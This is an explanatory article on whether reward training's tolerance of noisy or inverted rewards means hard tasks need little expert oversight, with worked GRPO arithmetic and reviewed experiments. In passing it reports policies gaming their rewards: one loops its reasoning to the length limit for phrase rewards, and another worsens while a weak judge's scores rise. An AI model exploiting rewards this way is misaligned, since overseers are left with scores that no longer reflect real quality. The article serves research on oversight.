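# Does reinforcement learning's tolerance of noisy rewards mean that hard tasks need little expert oversight?

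## Reward training, noisy rewards and scarce expert judgment

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict the next word across a vast collection of documents. They then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model answers questions, a judge scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. When the judge is an automatic check, such as an answer key for mathematics or unit tests for code (short programs that test the code), researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, introduced the term.

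Several research groups have reported that judges' mistakes do less damage to reward training than one would expect. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) inverted the rewards on a random 40% of mathematics questions, and their model's score on a standard test still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Other groups saw scores rise even when the rewards were random. If training tolerates so many wrong rewards, a few expert judgments might be enough for work that only experts can judge, such as research plans or security-critical code. Whether that follows depends first on how a reward changes a model.

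### From eight answers to one update

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because for any question it gives each possible answer some probability. One answer sampled from it is a rollout. Much of the work on noisy rewards uses an algorithm called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question (64 of them in the original runs). The judge gives each answer a reward, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result is the answer's advantage:

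advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

In the last step, the algorithm changes the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes this as the model growing more like the answers marked correct and less like the others. Training usually also includes clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain by shifting the probability of any piece of an answer, and a penalty that pulls the model back toward its starting version.

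In a group of eight answers with three correct, the average reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong one −0.375/0.484, or −0.77. The table shows the same group scored by a judge that makes mistakes. Its last column sums the advantages of the three correct answers, a rough measure of how strongly the update pushes toward them.

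| What the judge does | Group average | Advantages of the 3 correct answers | Advantages of the 5 wrong answers | Push toward correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores all eight correctly | 0.375 | +1.29 each | −0.77 each | +3.87 |
| Rewards one wrong answer | 0.5 | +1.00 each | +1.00 for the rewarded one, −1.00 for the other four | +3.00 |
| Refuses one correct answer | 0.25 | +1.73 for two, −0.58 for the refused one | −0.58 each | +2.89 |
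| Flips all eight rewards | 0.625 | −1.29 each | +0.77 each | −3.87 |

If one of the eight verdicts is wrong, about three quarters of the push toward right answers remains, because the other seven outweigh it. But the algorithm then either reinforces a wrong answer as strongly as the right ones or discourages a right answer along with the wrong ones.

Flipping all eight rewards reverses the sign of every advantage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) calculates the effect when the judge inverts whole groups with probability p and leaves the others alone. The expected advantage is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A, where A is the advantage under correct scoring. At p = 0.4, the expected advantage is a fifth of A and still has the correct sign, because on average six of every ten visits to such a question push the model in the right direction and four push it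 in the wrong one. At p = 0.5, the expected advantage is zero. Clipping makes the proportion inexact, as the paper also shows. This calculation explains much of why a 40% flip rate does less harm than one might expect.

On a hard question, all eight answers may be wrong. If the judge scores them correctly, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens if all eight are right. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the model learns nothing from such a group, apart from the effect of the penalty term.

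### How judges err

A judge's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it rewards, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers it doesn't reward. Subtracting both rates from one gives Youden's index, J. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a judge that rewards wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

Suppose a judge rewards 30% of wrong answers and fails to reward 20% of right ones. Right answers then receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, and the difference, 0.5, is J. This difference matters in training because subtracting the group average removes the 0.3 that right and wrong answers both receive, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) explains in its survey of 58 studies. In the mathematical model in *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026), a J above zero mainly sets how fast the policy learns.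 For the whole-group flips above, both error rates equal p, so J is 1 − 2p, the same factor as before.

J is an average, so it doesn't show which answers the judge gets wrong. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the answer is correct. A systematic error also depends on some other feature of the question or answer, so it recurs whenever that feature does. For example, a checker might reject "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2", or accept any answer containing a certain word. A policy can learn to write fractions or include that word, so the rates of systematic errors can change during training. The rates of random errors stay the same because they give the policy no such feature to exploit.

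It also matters whether the same error recurs. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a question came up, and they state that their controlled runs do not model persistent blind spots. A mistake in an answer key is one such blind spot, because it favours the same wrong answer every time the question comes up. Such mistakes can be common. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 600 examples from a widely used set of database-query problems by hand and corrected 372 of them.

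Suppose a judge inverts 20% of its verdicts on groups, and the policy trains on each question ten times. If the judge's errors are independent each time, a typical question produces eight updates in the right direction and two in the wrong one, and the policy should improve overall on nearly all questions. If the judge repeats the same errors, four questions in five produce ten good updates and the fifth produces ten bad ones. At the same 20% error rate, more passes over the same questions help in the first case and make the damage worse in the second.

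### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

The harm from a wrong reward also depends on how much the model has to learn from it. Elicitation means getting a model to use an ability it already has. For example, a model that solves a problem once in ten tries can already produce the solution, and training may only need to make it do so most of the time. That plausibly takes less information than teaching a method the model has never used.

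Researchers probe the difference with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each rollout has a 10% chance of being correct on every problem in a set, pass@1 is 10%, but pass@16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. Training that raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged for large k has probably made the policy more reliable without widening the range of problems it can solve. *DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, reported a similar result. Reinforcement learning raised the share of problems that a majority vote among the sampled answers got right, but not the share with at least one right answer.

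### Wrong judgments and missing judgments

Noisy supervision consists of many judgments, some of them wrong, while sparse supervision consists of few judgments, most of them right. In ordinary RLVR the judge scores every rollout. Zhu and Kang trained on 12,769 mathematics problems, with 16 answers per problem and three passes through the set, which required about 613,000 scores. A judge with a random error rate of 20% would still have got about 490,000 of them right, whereas an expert who reads 500 outputs with perfect accuracy supplies only 500 correct scores.

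Training on scarce data can still require an enormous number of judgments. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) treat scarce data, noisy rewards and proxy rewards as three separate conditions. In the scarcest version of the first, they train on only eight questions, but they repeat those questions to fill batches of 64, and one of their models kept improving for more than 300 updates. That comes to over 19,000 groups of answers, with every answer checked against a key. Checking with a key takes almost no work, because one correct solution serves for any number of attempts at a question. When an expert has to read each new attempt, the work grows with the number of attempts.

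Sparse expert oversight means that a trusted expert judges only a small share of the model's outputs. The rest either go unscored or get a cheaper score, often from another model, called a proxy reward. Experts can then use their limited time to train the proxy or to spot-check it, judging randomly chosen outputs to see how inaccurate the proxy's scores are. This scheme combines noisy supervision from the proxy with sparse supervision from the expert, and the two are not interchangeable. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that what a developer can observe during RLVR is not, in general, enough to detect the wrong answers a judge accepts, and they use partial audits of correctness to supply the missing information.

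### What makes a task hard

"Hard" is also ambiguous. A task may be hard because the model rarely succeeds at it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number is hard in this sense, though anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Training on such tasks is difficult because most groups of attempts contain no correct answer to reinforce. Experiments may exclude these tasks by design. Rahman and colleagues kept only problems that the model solved between one and fifteen times in sixteen tries, and they dropped their smaller models from one set of graph puzzles because those models never solved any.

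A task may instead be hard because nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one. More expert hours do not help much with such a task if the experts make the same mistakes each time. Research on scalable oversight usually concerns tasks of this kind. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that improving human judgment will probably not be enough for these tasks, because that judgment is itself limited. It discusses protocols that break a task into parts small enough for people to check.

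Finally, experts may be able to judge any given answer well, but only with a lot of time and effort. Buck Shlegeris (2024), in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that this is the more central case. He pictures AI systems that take many actions, any one of which people could understand if they investigated it for long enough, but they don't have time to do that for all of them. A developer therefore has to decide how much human labour to spend on each action, which determines how subtle a problem the overseers will catch. In an example from the discussion below his post, a coding system adds a feature to a large code base. A reviewer can work out whether the change is any good and whether it opens a security hole, but only by understanding the surrounding code and the tests, and perhaps the whole record of what the system did.

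Shlegeris expects this to matter most for early, very capable systems that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could do something dangerous that an AI project would miss if it spent its whole budget on checking that one action, but very plausible that the project would miss it on a realistic budget. For training, he suggests that the best strategy may be to use "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use now, and that researchers could slowly produce a couple of labels themselves. He also distinguishes throughput, the number of labels a budget buys, from latency, the delay before they arrive, because training on a model's fresh outputs works worse when the labels come late.

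Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to write short stories and plans for research experiments, with a stronger model standing in for the expert. Training directly on that model's scores took on the order of 100,000 scored samples. If each sample took an hour to score, a human expert would need about fifty years of full-time work. The practical question is therefore whether a few hundred or a few thousand judgments could work as well as 100,000.

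The three kinds of difficulty often occur together. A model may seldom write a good plan for a new line of research, and reviewers may disagree about which plans are good and need a day to read each one properly. But the argument that hard tasks need little expert oversight is strongest when the only difficulty is the time experts need, because their few judgments are at least good.

### The inference in steps

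Spelled out, the reasoning from noisy rewards to scarce experts needs five premises:

1. Reward training still improves a language model greatly when many of its rewards are wrong.
2. It does so because rewards mainly elicit abilities the model has from pretraining, and elicitation takes little information about which answers are right.
3. On hard tasks, too, models already have the abilities they need, and they succeed often enough for rewards to act on.
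4. On hard tasks, too, judging errors are of the kind that training tolerates, random rather than systematic.
5. Training that tolerates many wrong judgments can also manage with few expert ones.

Conclusion: a small number of expert judgments is enough to train models on hard tasks.

Premises 3 and 4 extend the laboratory results to hard tasks, and premise 5 is that training which tolerates wrong judgments also tolerates missing ones. The conclusion could be true even if this argument fails. For instance, Ye and Benton have their expert write detailed comments, and a page of comments may be as useful as many bare scores for reasons unrelated to noise.

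Published support for the premises is uneven. Lv and colleagues defend the first two, but only for models that already reason well; the Llama model they tested tolerated noise poorly. Zhu and Kang call premise 1 the noise robustness hypothesis and reject it. Premise 5 is mostly something a reader might add. Lv and colleagues had in mind imperfect reward models, which score every answer, and Plesner and colleagues decline to draw even a general tolerance threshold from their results. Shlegeris did foresee training on few, costly labels, but he said it would depend on how much very powerful models learn from each label, which he left as an open question.

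## The case that noise tolerance makes a little expert signal enough

The argument that a little expert signal is enough starts from experiments in which researchers deliberately corrupted the rewards and the policy still improved almost as much as it did with correct ones.

### Inverted rewards in mathematics

Lv and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B, Alibaba's open model of about seven billion parameters, on 57,000 mathematics problems. They used four rollouts per problem, and a program compared each final answer with a key. They trained the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. In PPO, a second network learns to predict the reward, and an answer's advantage depends on how far its reward exceeds the prediction.

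To add noise, they selected each question with probability p and inverted the rewards of all four of its answers. They considered inverting single answers too mild a test. They argued that when only some right answers earn a reward, useful rewards become sparser, which slows training but hardly changes the final score, though they reported no experiment to support this.

They raised p from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points and tracked accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. Accuracy started at about 5% and peaked at 75.85% with clean rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of questions inverted, so the noise reduced a gain of about seventy points by less than four. At lower rates, the policy learned about as fast as with clean rewards and ended at a similar level. At 50%, training collapsed. Two other tests, one on graduate-level science and one from a mathematics competition,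 showed a similar pattern with larger swings. On these tests, the run with 20% of questions inverted peaked above the clean one.

Scores levelled off within 150 updates of 128 questions each, which is at most 19,200 questions, or about a third of the pool. By then the policy had probably been trained on each question no more than once, which favours noise tolerance because a wrong reward could not recur on the same question.

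Noise tolerance varied by model. Qwen-2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family, also tolerated a 40% flip rate, though it learned more slowly. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models even with clean rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at a 30% flip rate. Lv and colleagues restrict their conclusion to models that already reason well, and add that weaker models are of little practical interest.

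An optimist can expect better models to meet this condition. Rahman and colleagues found some support for that. They trained Llama-3.2-3B further on mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. Reinforcement learning then improved the model with scarce data, with noisy rewards and with proxy rewards, whereas it had failed in all three settings without the extra training. But the preparation has to fit the task. Their Qwen models tolerated wrong labels in mathematics and science, but on graph puzzles, which pretraining data rarely include, the gains shrank once half or more of the training questions had wrong labels. A generally strong model may therefore still tolerate noise poorly on a hard task that is new to it.

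### What wrong rewards can teach

Lv and colleagues wanted to know why rewarding wrong answers did so little harm. They suspected that a wrong answer often contains good reasoning, so rewarding it still teaches something useful. To test this, they stopped checking answers. They collected 40 phrases common in the outputs of the model trained on clean rewards, such as "we know that" and "first I need to", and gave the policy a reward of 0.025 for each one that appeared. They also penalized plain repetition.

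Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, within six points of the clean run, and then declined. The policy had learned to keep revisiting its reasoning until it reached the length limit without giving a final answer. In one published example, it had already found the correct answer. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning mostly activates reasoning the model acquired in pretraining and teaches little new knowledge.

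The phrase reward depended on correctness more than it appears to. The phrases came from a model trained with correct rewards, although they were also frequent in models trained with noisy ones. Someone also had to check answers on a test set to know when accuracy peaked. An optimist could reply that this takes far less checking than scoring every rollout, and that a small expert budget could cover it.

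The same paper also tested judges that make their own mistakes. It used NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, a set of about 40,000 open-ended requests, each with two responses that annotators had rated for helpfulness. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which response people preferred, and kept versions that were 85%, 75% and 65% accurate. Each version then served as the judge in a training run of 200 updates. OpenAI's GPT-4o and three graduate students compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the policy trained with the 85% judge won more often than it lost, by only 4 percentage points against the policy trained with the 75% judge and by about 25 points against the one trained with the 65% judge.

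The small difference between 85% and 75% accuracy helps anyone short of expert labels, because a less accurate reward model should need fewer of them. The drop at 65% is harder to reconcile with the mathematics results. Each pair contains one better and one worse response, so if the accuracy figures count single responses, J is twice the accuracy minus one, which gives 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. In mathematics, inverting the rewards on 40% of questions lowered J to 0.2 but did little damage. Lv and colleagues point out that the weakest judge also scored most responses near one half, which made good and bad responses harder to tell apart, and they could not separate this effect from that of its lower accuracy. When they added the phrase reward to this judge's low scores, the gap shrank from 25 points to 8.

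### Noisy unit tests in programming

Plesner and colleagues repeated the whole-group inversions on programming tasks. Their main experiments used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B, a later Alibaba model, on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and scored each program with unit tests. They tried four types of artificial noise but ran only whole-group inversion with several random seeds per noise rate. The table gives the average score at two fixed points late in training, which avoids selecting each run's best score. A score of 1 means every program passed all its tests.

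| Share of groups inverted | Average score | Difference from clean training, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (runs varied too widely for a useful interval) |

The average loss stayed below one point up to 20% noise and reached two points at 30%. The intervals include losses of nearly three points at 20% and four at 30%. They cover only the variation between training runs, because every run used the same 90 validation problems. At 40% noise, the loss was more than twice what Lv and colleagues measured in mathematics.

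Two details of the set-up might make its noise easier to tolerate than a real judge's errors. The noise was redrawn each time a question came up, so errors tended to cancel out. The researchers also never corrupted the quarter-point penalty for answers that contained no code. Early in training, many answers ran out of space before reaching any code, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish, which the penalty made possible even at 50% inversion.

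Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in mathematics but not here. Its best score was 0.658 with clean rewards and between 0.643 and 0.678 with noisy ones, although each noisy setting was run only once. The collapse in mathematics may have been due as much to the task or the training method as to the model.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that read the code and predicted whether it would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then got worse while the judge's scores for it rose. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the small one accepted more bad ones. Each result comes from one run, but an optimist still has to explain why inverting a fifth of all groups at random lowered performance by less than one point, while using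 the small judge lowered it by about twenty.

### Why random errors slow training without reversing it

Rad and colleagues offer a theory of why training tolerates random errors. In it, the policy has success rate s on a given question, and right answers earn on average J more reward than wrong ones.

GRPO divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. In a large group, right answers therefore have a higher expected advantage than wrong ones by

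advantage gap = J / σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q))

and q is the share of all answers that the judge rewards. Since σ is positive whenever the rewards vary at all, noise can shrink the gap but cannot change its sign unless J itself changes sign.

For example, suppose the policy is right half the time. With a perfect judge, q and σ are both 0.5, so the gap is 1/0.5, or 2. With a judge whose J is 0.5, like the one in the earlier example, σ is almost 0.5 and the gap is about 1. If the judge errs on 40% of both right and wrong answers, J is 0.2 and the gap is 0.4, a fifth of its size with a perfect judge.

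The gap determines how fast the success rate changes over training time t:

ds/dt = η × (J / σ) × [s(1 − s)]²

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The factor s(1 − s) enters once because updates are strongest when right and wrong answers are both common, and again because the same push moves a probability most when the probability is near the middle of its range. The paper also covers a fuller version, in which the policy chooses among several right and several wrong methods. That adds another factor, but it is always positive, so the direction still depends only on J.

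If J is above zero, the success rate rises towards 1. If J is below zero, it falls towards 0, and if J is exactly zero, it has no tendency to move either way. Rad and colleagues summarize the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that noise affects how fast the policy reaches the right answer but not whether it does. They estimate that at a J of 0.5, noise roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. Image classifiers have a similar threshold. A network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty random labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one.

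The prediction holds only if the policy succeeds at least occasionally, since s = 0 makes the expression zero. Noise can also slow learning by more than a fixed factor. With a judge that never rejects a right answer, the remaining error rate eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², so cutting it tenfold takes about three times as long. With any constant false negative rate, it shrinks in proportion to 1/t, and the same improvement takes ten times as long. A penalty that pulls the policy back toward its starting version also makes the final result depend on J, because the policy settles where the reward and the penalty balance, and a weaker reward leaves it closer to where it began. Lv, Plesner and Rad and their colleagues all trained without this penalty, so their experiments do not show how much it would matter.

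Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems. They corrupted the verdicts on individual answers at rates chosen to give different values of J, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 updates. The table shows the share of held-out problems that the trained policy solved on the first attempt.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved | Change from the untrained model, in points |
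|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

The boundary between gain and loss falls where the theory predicts. A judge that missed 70% of right answers still produced two fifths of the full gain, while a coin flip produced almost none. In the bottom row, a judge only slightly worse than a coin flip wiped out nearly all of the model's ability. The two middle rows have the same J but different gains. The formula accounts for this because false positives raise σ more than false negatives do when most answers are wrong.

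The test is weaker evidence about final performance, because after a fixed number of updates, a policy that learns slowly looks the same as one that will level off lower. Rad and colleagues take no position on where their noisy runs would have ended. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports a gap that persisted with much more compute.

### From any useful judge to a few expert judgments

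If any positive J is enough, an expert does not have to be accurate or judge everything. Suppose an expert scores a random fifth of the groups perfectly and leaves the rest unscored. The average push is then a fifth of the push with full supervision. A judge who inverts 40% of groups gives the same average, but the expert's unscored groups never push in the wrong direction. The variance of the push across groups is also only a sixth as large with the expert as with the noisy judge (0.16 against 0.96, taking each full push as 1). A policy that can learn from the noisy judge should therefore learn at least as well from the expert. If that holds for PPO too, correct scores on a fifth of the questions should have brought Lv and colleagues' model to about 72%.

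Plesner and colleagues report a result that fits this reasoning, though they do not use it this way. In one of their designs, the judge can make two errors in each group, independently and at random. It can withhold the reward from all right answers, and it can reward all wrong ones. When it makes exactly one of these errors, every answer gets the same reward, so the group provides no signal about correctness. If each error has a 40% chance, 36% of groups stay intact, 16% are reversed and 48% provide no signal, so the average push is again a fifth. The policy's score peaked at 0.851, compared with an average of 0.817 when the judge inverted 40% of groups outright. The 0.851 comes from a single run, so it is only weak evidence that missing signals do less harm than wrong ones.

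Rough judgments could also save time. At one hour per sample, fully supervising the 100,000 samples in Ye and Benton's experiments would take an expert about fifty years. Suppose the expert instead skims each sample for five minutes, and J falls from 1 to 0.5. On Rad and colleagues' estimate, training then needs twice as many samples, but the total falls to about 17,000 hours, or eight years. In general, skimming saves time if it cuts the time per judgment by a larger factor than it cuts J.

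Eight years is still too long for most projects, so the optimistic argument is strongest when a cheap judge does the scoring and the expert only checks that the judge's J is positive. This check takes few judgments. Suppose the expert spot-checks 400 outputs and finds 200 right and 200 wrong. If the cheap judge rewarded 30% of the wrong ones and rejected 20% of the right ones, the estimate of J is 0.5, give or take 0.08. That margin depends on the number of spot-checks, so it is the same whether the cheap judge later scores ten thousand rollouts or ten million. Rad and colleagues advise developers to measure or estimate J early. They also note that error rates may drift as the policy and the judge change, so the expert would have to repeat the check, but ten rounds would still take only 4,000 judgments.

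The same spot-checks could help correct the rewards. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2026) describes a method that estimates how often the judge flips a reward, then adjusts the training signal so that the errors cancel on average. With ordinary reward models as judges, the method raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 on code. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, comparing answers within a group already reduces the effect of errors on individual answers.

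For tasks with a definite answer, even less expert labour may be enough. When Rahman and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics on eight questions, it gained about 30 points on MATH-500 before its training reward levelled off. At the same point in training, a run with 2,048 questions was no better on average across their mathematics tests. An expert who solved those eight problems would have supplied the whole answer key, though research plans and short stories have no answer key.

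None of these authors says outright that a few expert judgments are enough for hard tasks, so that conclusion is an inference from their results. Rad and colleagues come closest when they write that "additional compute can compensate for imperfect data label/reward signal", but this is about the quality of judgments and doesn't address how many are needed. Lv and colleagues suggest that developers can worry less about having the most accurate reward model, but they also found their 65% model inadequate as the only source of reward. Ye and Benton study scarce expert judgments, but they do not rely on noise tolerance, and they expect such training to need substantial improvements in data efficiency.

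## The case that tolerating noise is different from needing few labels

An expert who scores a random fifth of the questions perfectly should teach a policy at least as well as a judge who inverts the scores on 40% of them. But the expert's workload depends on how many questions that fifth contains. Lv and colleagues used up to 19,200 questions, with four answers each, before performance levelled off. A fifth of that is 3,840 questions, or 15,360 answers. At an hour per answer, scoring them would take one expert more than seven years of full-time work.

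The statistical objection to premise 5 is that training survives random errors because they cancel out over a very large number of judgments, which sparse oversight doesn't provide.

### Why the number of judgments matters

Suppose a judge errs at random on 40% of its verdicts. If it could rule on the same answer repeatedly, with independent errors each time, a majority of five verdicts would be right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Reward training has a similar effect because it adds up many small updates, though it doesn't take votes.

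To see how many extra verdicts noise costs, count each verdict as +1 or −1. A rollout's contribution to the update is its verdict times the parameter change that would make that answer more probable. With a perfect judge, these contributions have a mean m, which points toward better answers, and a spread s, which comes mostly from the variety of the answers. Random flips multiply the mean by J. They barely change the spread, because a flipped contribution is as large as before. Over N rollouts the mean adds up in proportion to N and the random part only in proportion to √N, so

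signal-to-noise ratio = J × (m / s) × √N

A noisy judge therefore needs 1/J² times as many verdicts as a perfect one to give an equally reliable update.

| Share of verdicts flipped | J | Verdicts needed to match one perfect verdict | Most information per verdict, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.531 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.278 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 | 0.119 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 | 0.029 |
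| 45% | 0.1 | 100 | 0.007 |

The rule assumes that errors are independent, that the policy changes little while the verdicts accumulate, and that any single rollout provides little information about the right direction.

Rad and colleagues estimated a smaller slowdown, with training taking about 1/J times as many steps, or twice as many at a J of 0.5. Their theory models the average update, which leaves out sampling noise. With few judgments, sampling noise is likely to be the main obstacle, and the increase is then closer to fourfold. An expert who skims each sample in five minutes would then need about 33,000 hours, or 17 years, rather than the eight years implied by the smaller estimate. That is still less than the fifty years that careful reading would take.

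In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues prove that an expert auditing a cheap judge can measure J to a given relative accuracy with a number of labelled examples proportional to 1/J², so the same square appears here. Four hundred spot-checks measured a J of 0.5 to within 0.08 in the earlier example, but they would measure a J of 0.1 only to within about 0.10, which is barely enough to tell a weakly useful judge from a useless one. In one experiment, El Mansouri and colleagues set aside about 1,500 examples to measure J, and their bound still allowed relative errors of roughly 18% and 24% for the two reward models. They created the wrong answers by altering numbers in correct solutions. A judge may catch these errors more easily than a policy's own mistakes, in which case the measured J would be too high.

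### How much information the noisy rewards carried

Information theory gives a second way to count. A perfect verdict on an answer that is as likely to be right as wrong carries one bit. If the judge flips verdicts with probability e, each one carries at most

1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. At e = 0.4 this is 1 − 0.971, or 0.029. When J is small, the expression is close to 0.72 × J², so the information falls with the square of J as well.

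Lv and colleagues inverted all four rewards for a question together, so the rewards still correctly showed which answers had the same verdict, and the noise affected only which group was marked right. Each question therefore supplied one noisy verdict, worth 0.029 bits. The paper gives a batch size of 128 but doesn't specify whether that counts questions or answers. If it counts questions, the 150 steps used 19,200 verdicts, or about 560 bits in total. If it counts answers, they used 4,800 verdicts, or about 140 bits.

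One hundred error-free expert labels provide at most 100 bits of information about which answers are right. On the likelier reading of the batch size, a run with rewards inverted on 40% of its questions still received five or six times that much, so its success is not evidence that 100 labels would have been enough.

### Skipping outputs or filling in their scores

Suppose an expert judges a random 1% of a policy's outputs, and the developer wants an update as reliable as one from 1,000 perfect verdicts. The amount of expert work this takes depends heavily on what the developer does with the other 99%.

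| Treatment of the outputs the expert does not judge | J over all scored outputs | Outputs needed | Expert verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are none, because the expert judges everything | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Training skips them | 1 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| A coin flip scores them | 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| A cheap judge with a J of 0.5 scores them | 0.505 | about 3,900 | about 39 |

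If experts label 1% of outputs and the rest are skipped, training needs 100 times as many outputs as full labelling and saves no expert work. If coin flips label the rest instead, each error rate is 0.99 × 0.5, or 49.5%, so J is 0.01 and 1/J² is 10,000. The developer then needs ten million outputs, and experts have to label 100,000 of them. Training would in a sense tolerate an error rate of 49.5%, but it would need 100 times as many expert verdicts as training with no noise.

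The coin flips do harm because the algorithm treats them the same way as the expert's verdicts. With real spot-checks, the developer knows which answers the expert hasn't judged and can leave them out. But if the expert picks single answers at random, most judged answers have no other judged answer to the same prompt for GRPO to compare them with, so the expert should judge all the answers to each prompt they select.

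Only the cheap judge in the last row reduces the expert's work, and it does so by providing nearly all of the training signal. Without the expert's 39 verdicts, the number of outputs needed would rise only from 3,900 to 4,000. The expert would do more good by checking and improving the judge. The figures in that row also assume that the cheap judge's errors are random, which noise tolerance doesn't show.

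All these figures are for a perfect expert and a policy that stays roughly the same throughout. The policy probably changes more than that over ten million outputs, so the ratios are more reliable than the totals.

### Errors that come back

More judgments help only if they bring new errors. If the errors in n verdicts have a correlation of ρ with one another, the verdicts are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

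independent ones. At ρ = 0 this is n. At ρ = 1 it is 1, however large n becomes. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 among a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question. By this formula, eight such verdicts are worth about 1.7 independent ones, although shared difficulty may account for part of the correlation.

A mistake in an answer key is the same on every pass through the data, so training longer never averages it out for that question. Other questions can still outweigh it if their errors are unrelated, because what the policy learns from one question affects its answers to others. But if the same feature misleads the judge on many questions, adding more questions doesn't help either. Zhu and Kang think that faults in checking software are often fixable, but that wrong annotations are a lasting bottleneck.

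### Whether more rollouts close the gap

A developer can average over more noisy rewards by sampling more rollouts per question. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues tested how much this helps. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They flipped verdicts on individual answers, varying the false positive and false negative rates independently between 0 and 50%. They tested each combination of rates with 8, 16 and 32 rollouts per question, for a total of 108 runs per model. Each run used one random seed and one pass through the data.

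More rollouts improved accuracy overall, but runs with heavy noise remained less accurate. In a formula the researchers fitted to the larger model's results, each doubling of rollouts adds 3.4 points, while error rates of 40% in both directions subtract about 18. On that trend, closing the gap would take more than five doublings. They conclude that computation can't replace a good verifier, which contradicts the prediction of "rate, not fate".

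The formula is unreliable at low error rates. It implies that training with a judge that makes only one type of error, at a 30% rate, would give accuracy about eight points higher than training with a perfect judge. The researchers suggest that false positives might help by perturbing the training, but they also describe false negatives as harmful at every rate, which contradicts their formula. Each setting was run with only one seed, so the broad decline under heavy noise is more trustworthy than the effects at low error rates.

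Their appendix gives the optimistic view more support. In it, they set both error rates equal and tried between 4 and 64 rollouts. The larger model did better with 64 rollouts and 30% errors than with 4 rollouts and no errors, and the smaller model did so even at 40% errors. Under the 1/J² rule, offsetting the noise takes 6.3 times as many verdicts at 30% and 25 times as many at 40%, so a sixteenfold increase did at least as well as the rule predicts. Training can thus overcome heavy noise, at least relative to a weak baseline. But every additional rollout needed its own verdict, so what the researchers call compute includes sixteen times as many judgments. These take almost no effort with an answer key, but a developer with few expert hours would struggle to supply them.

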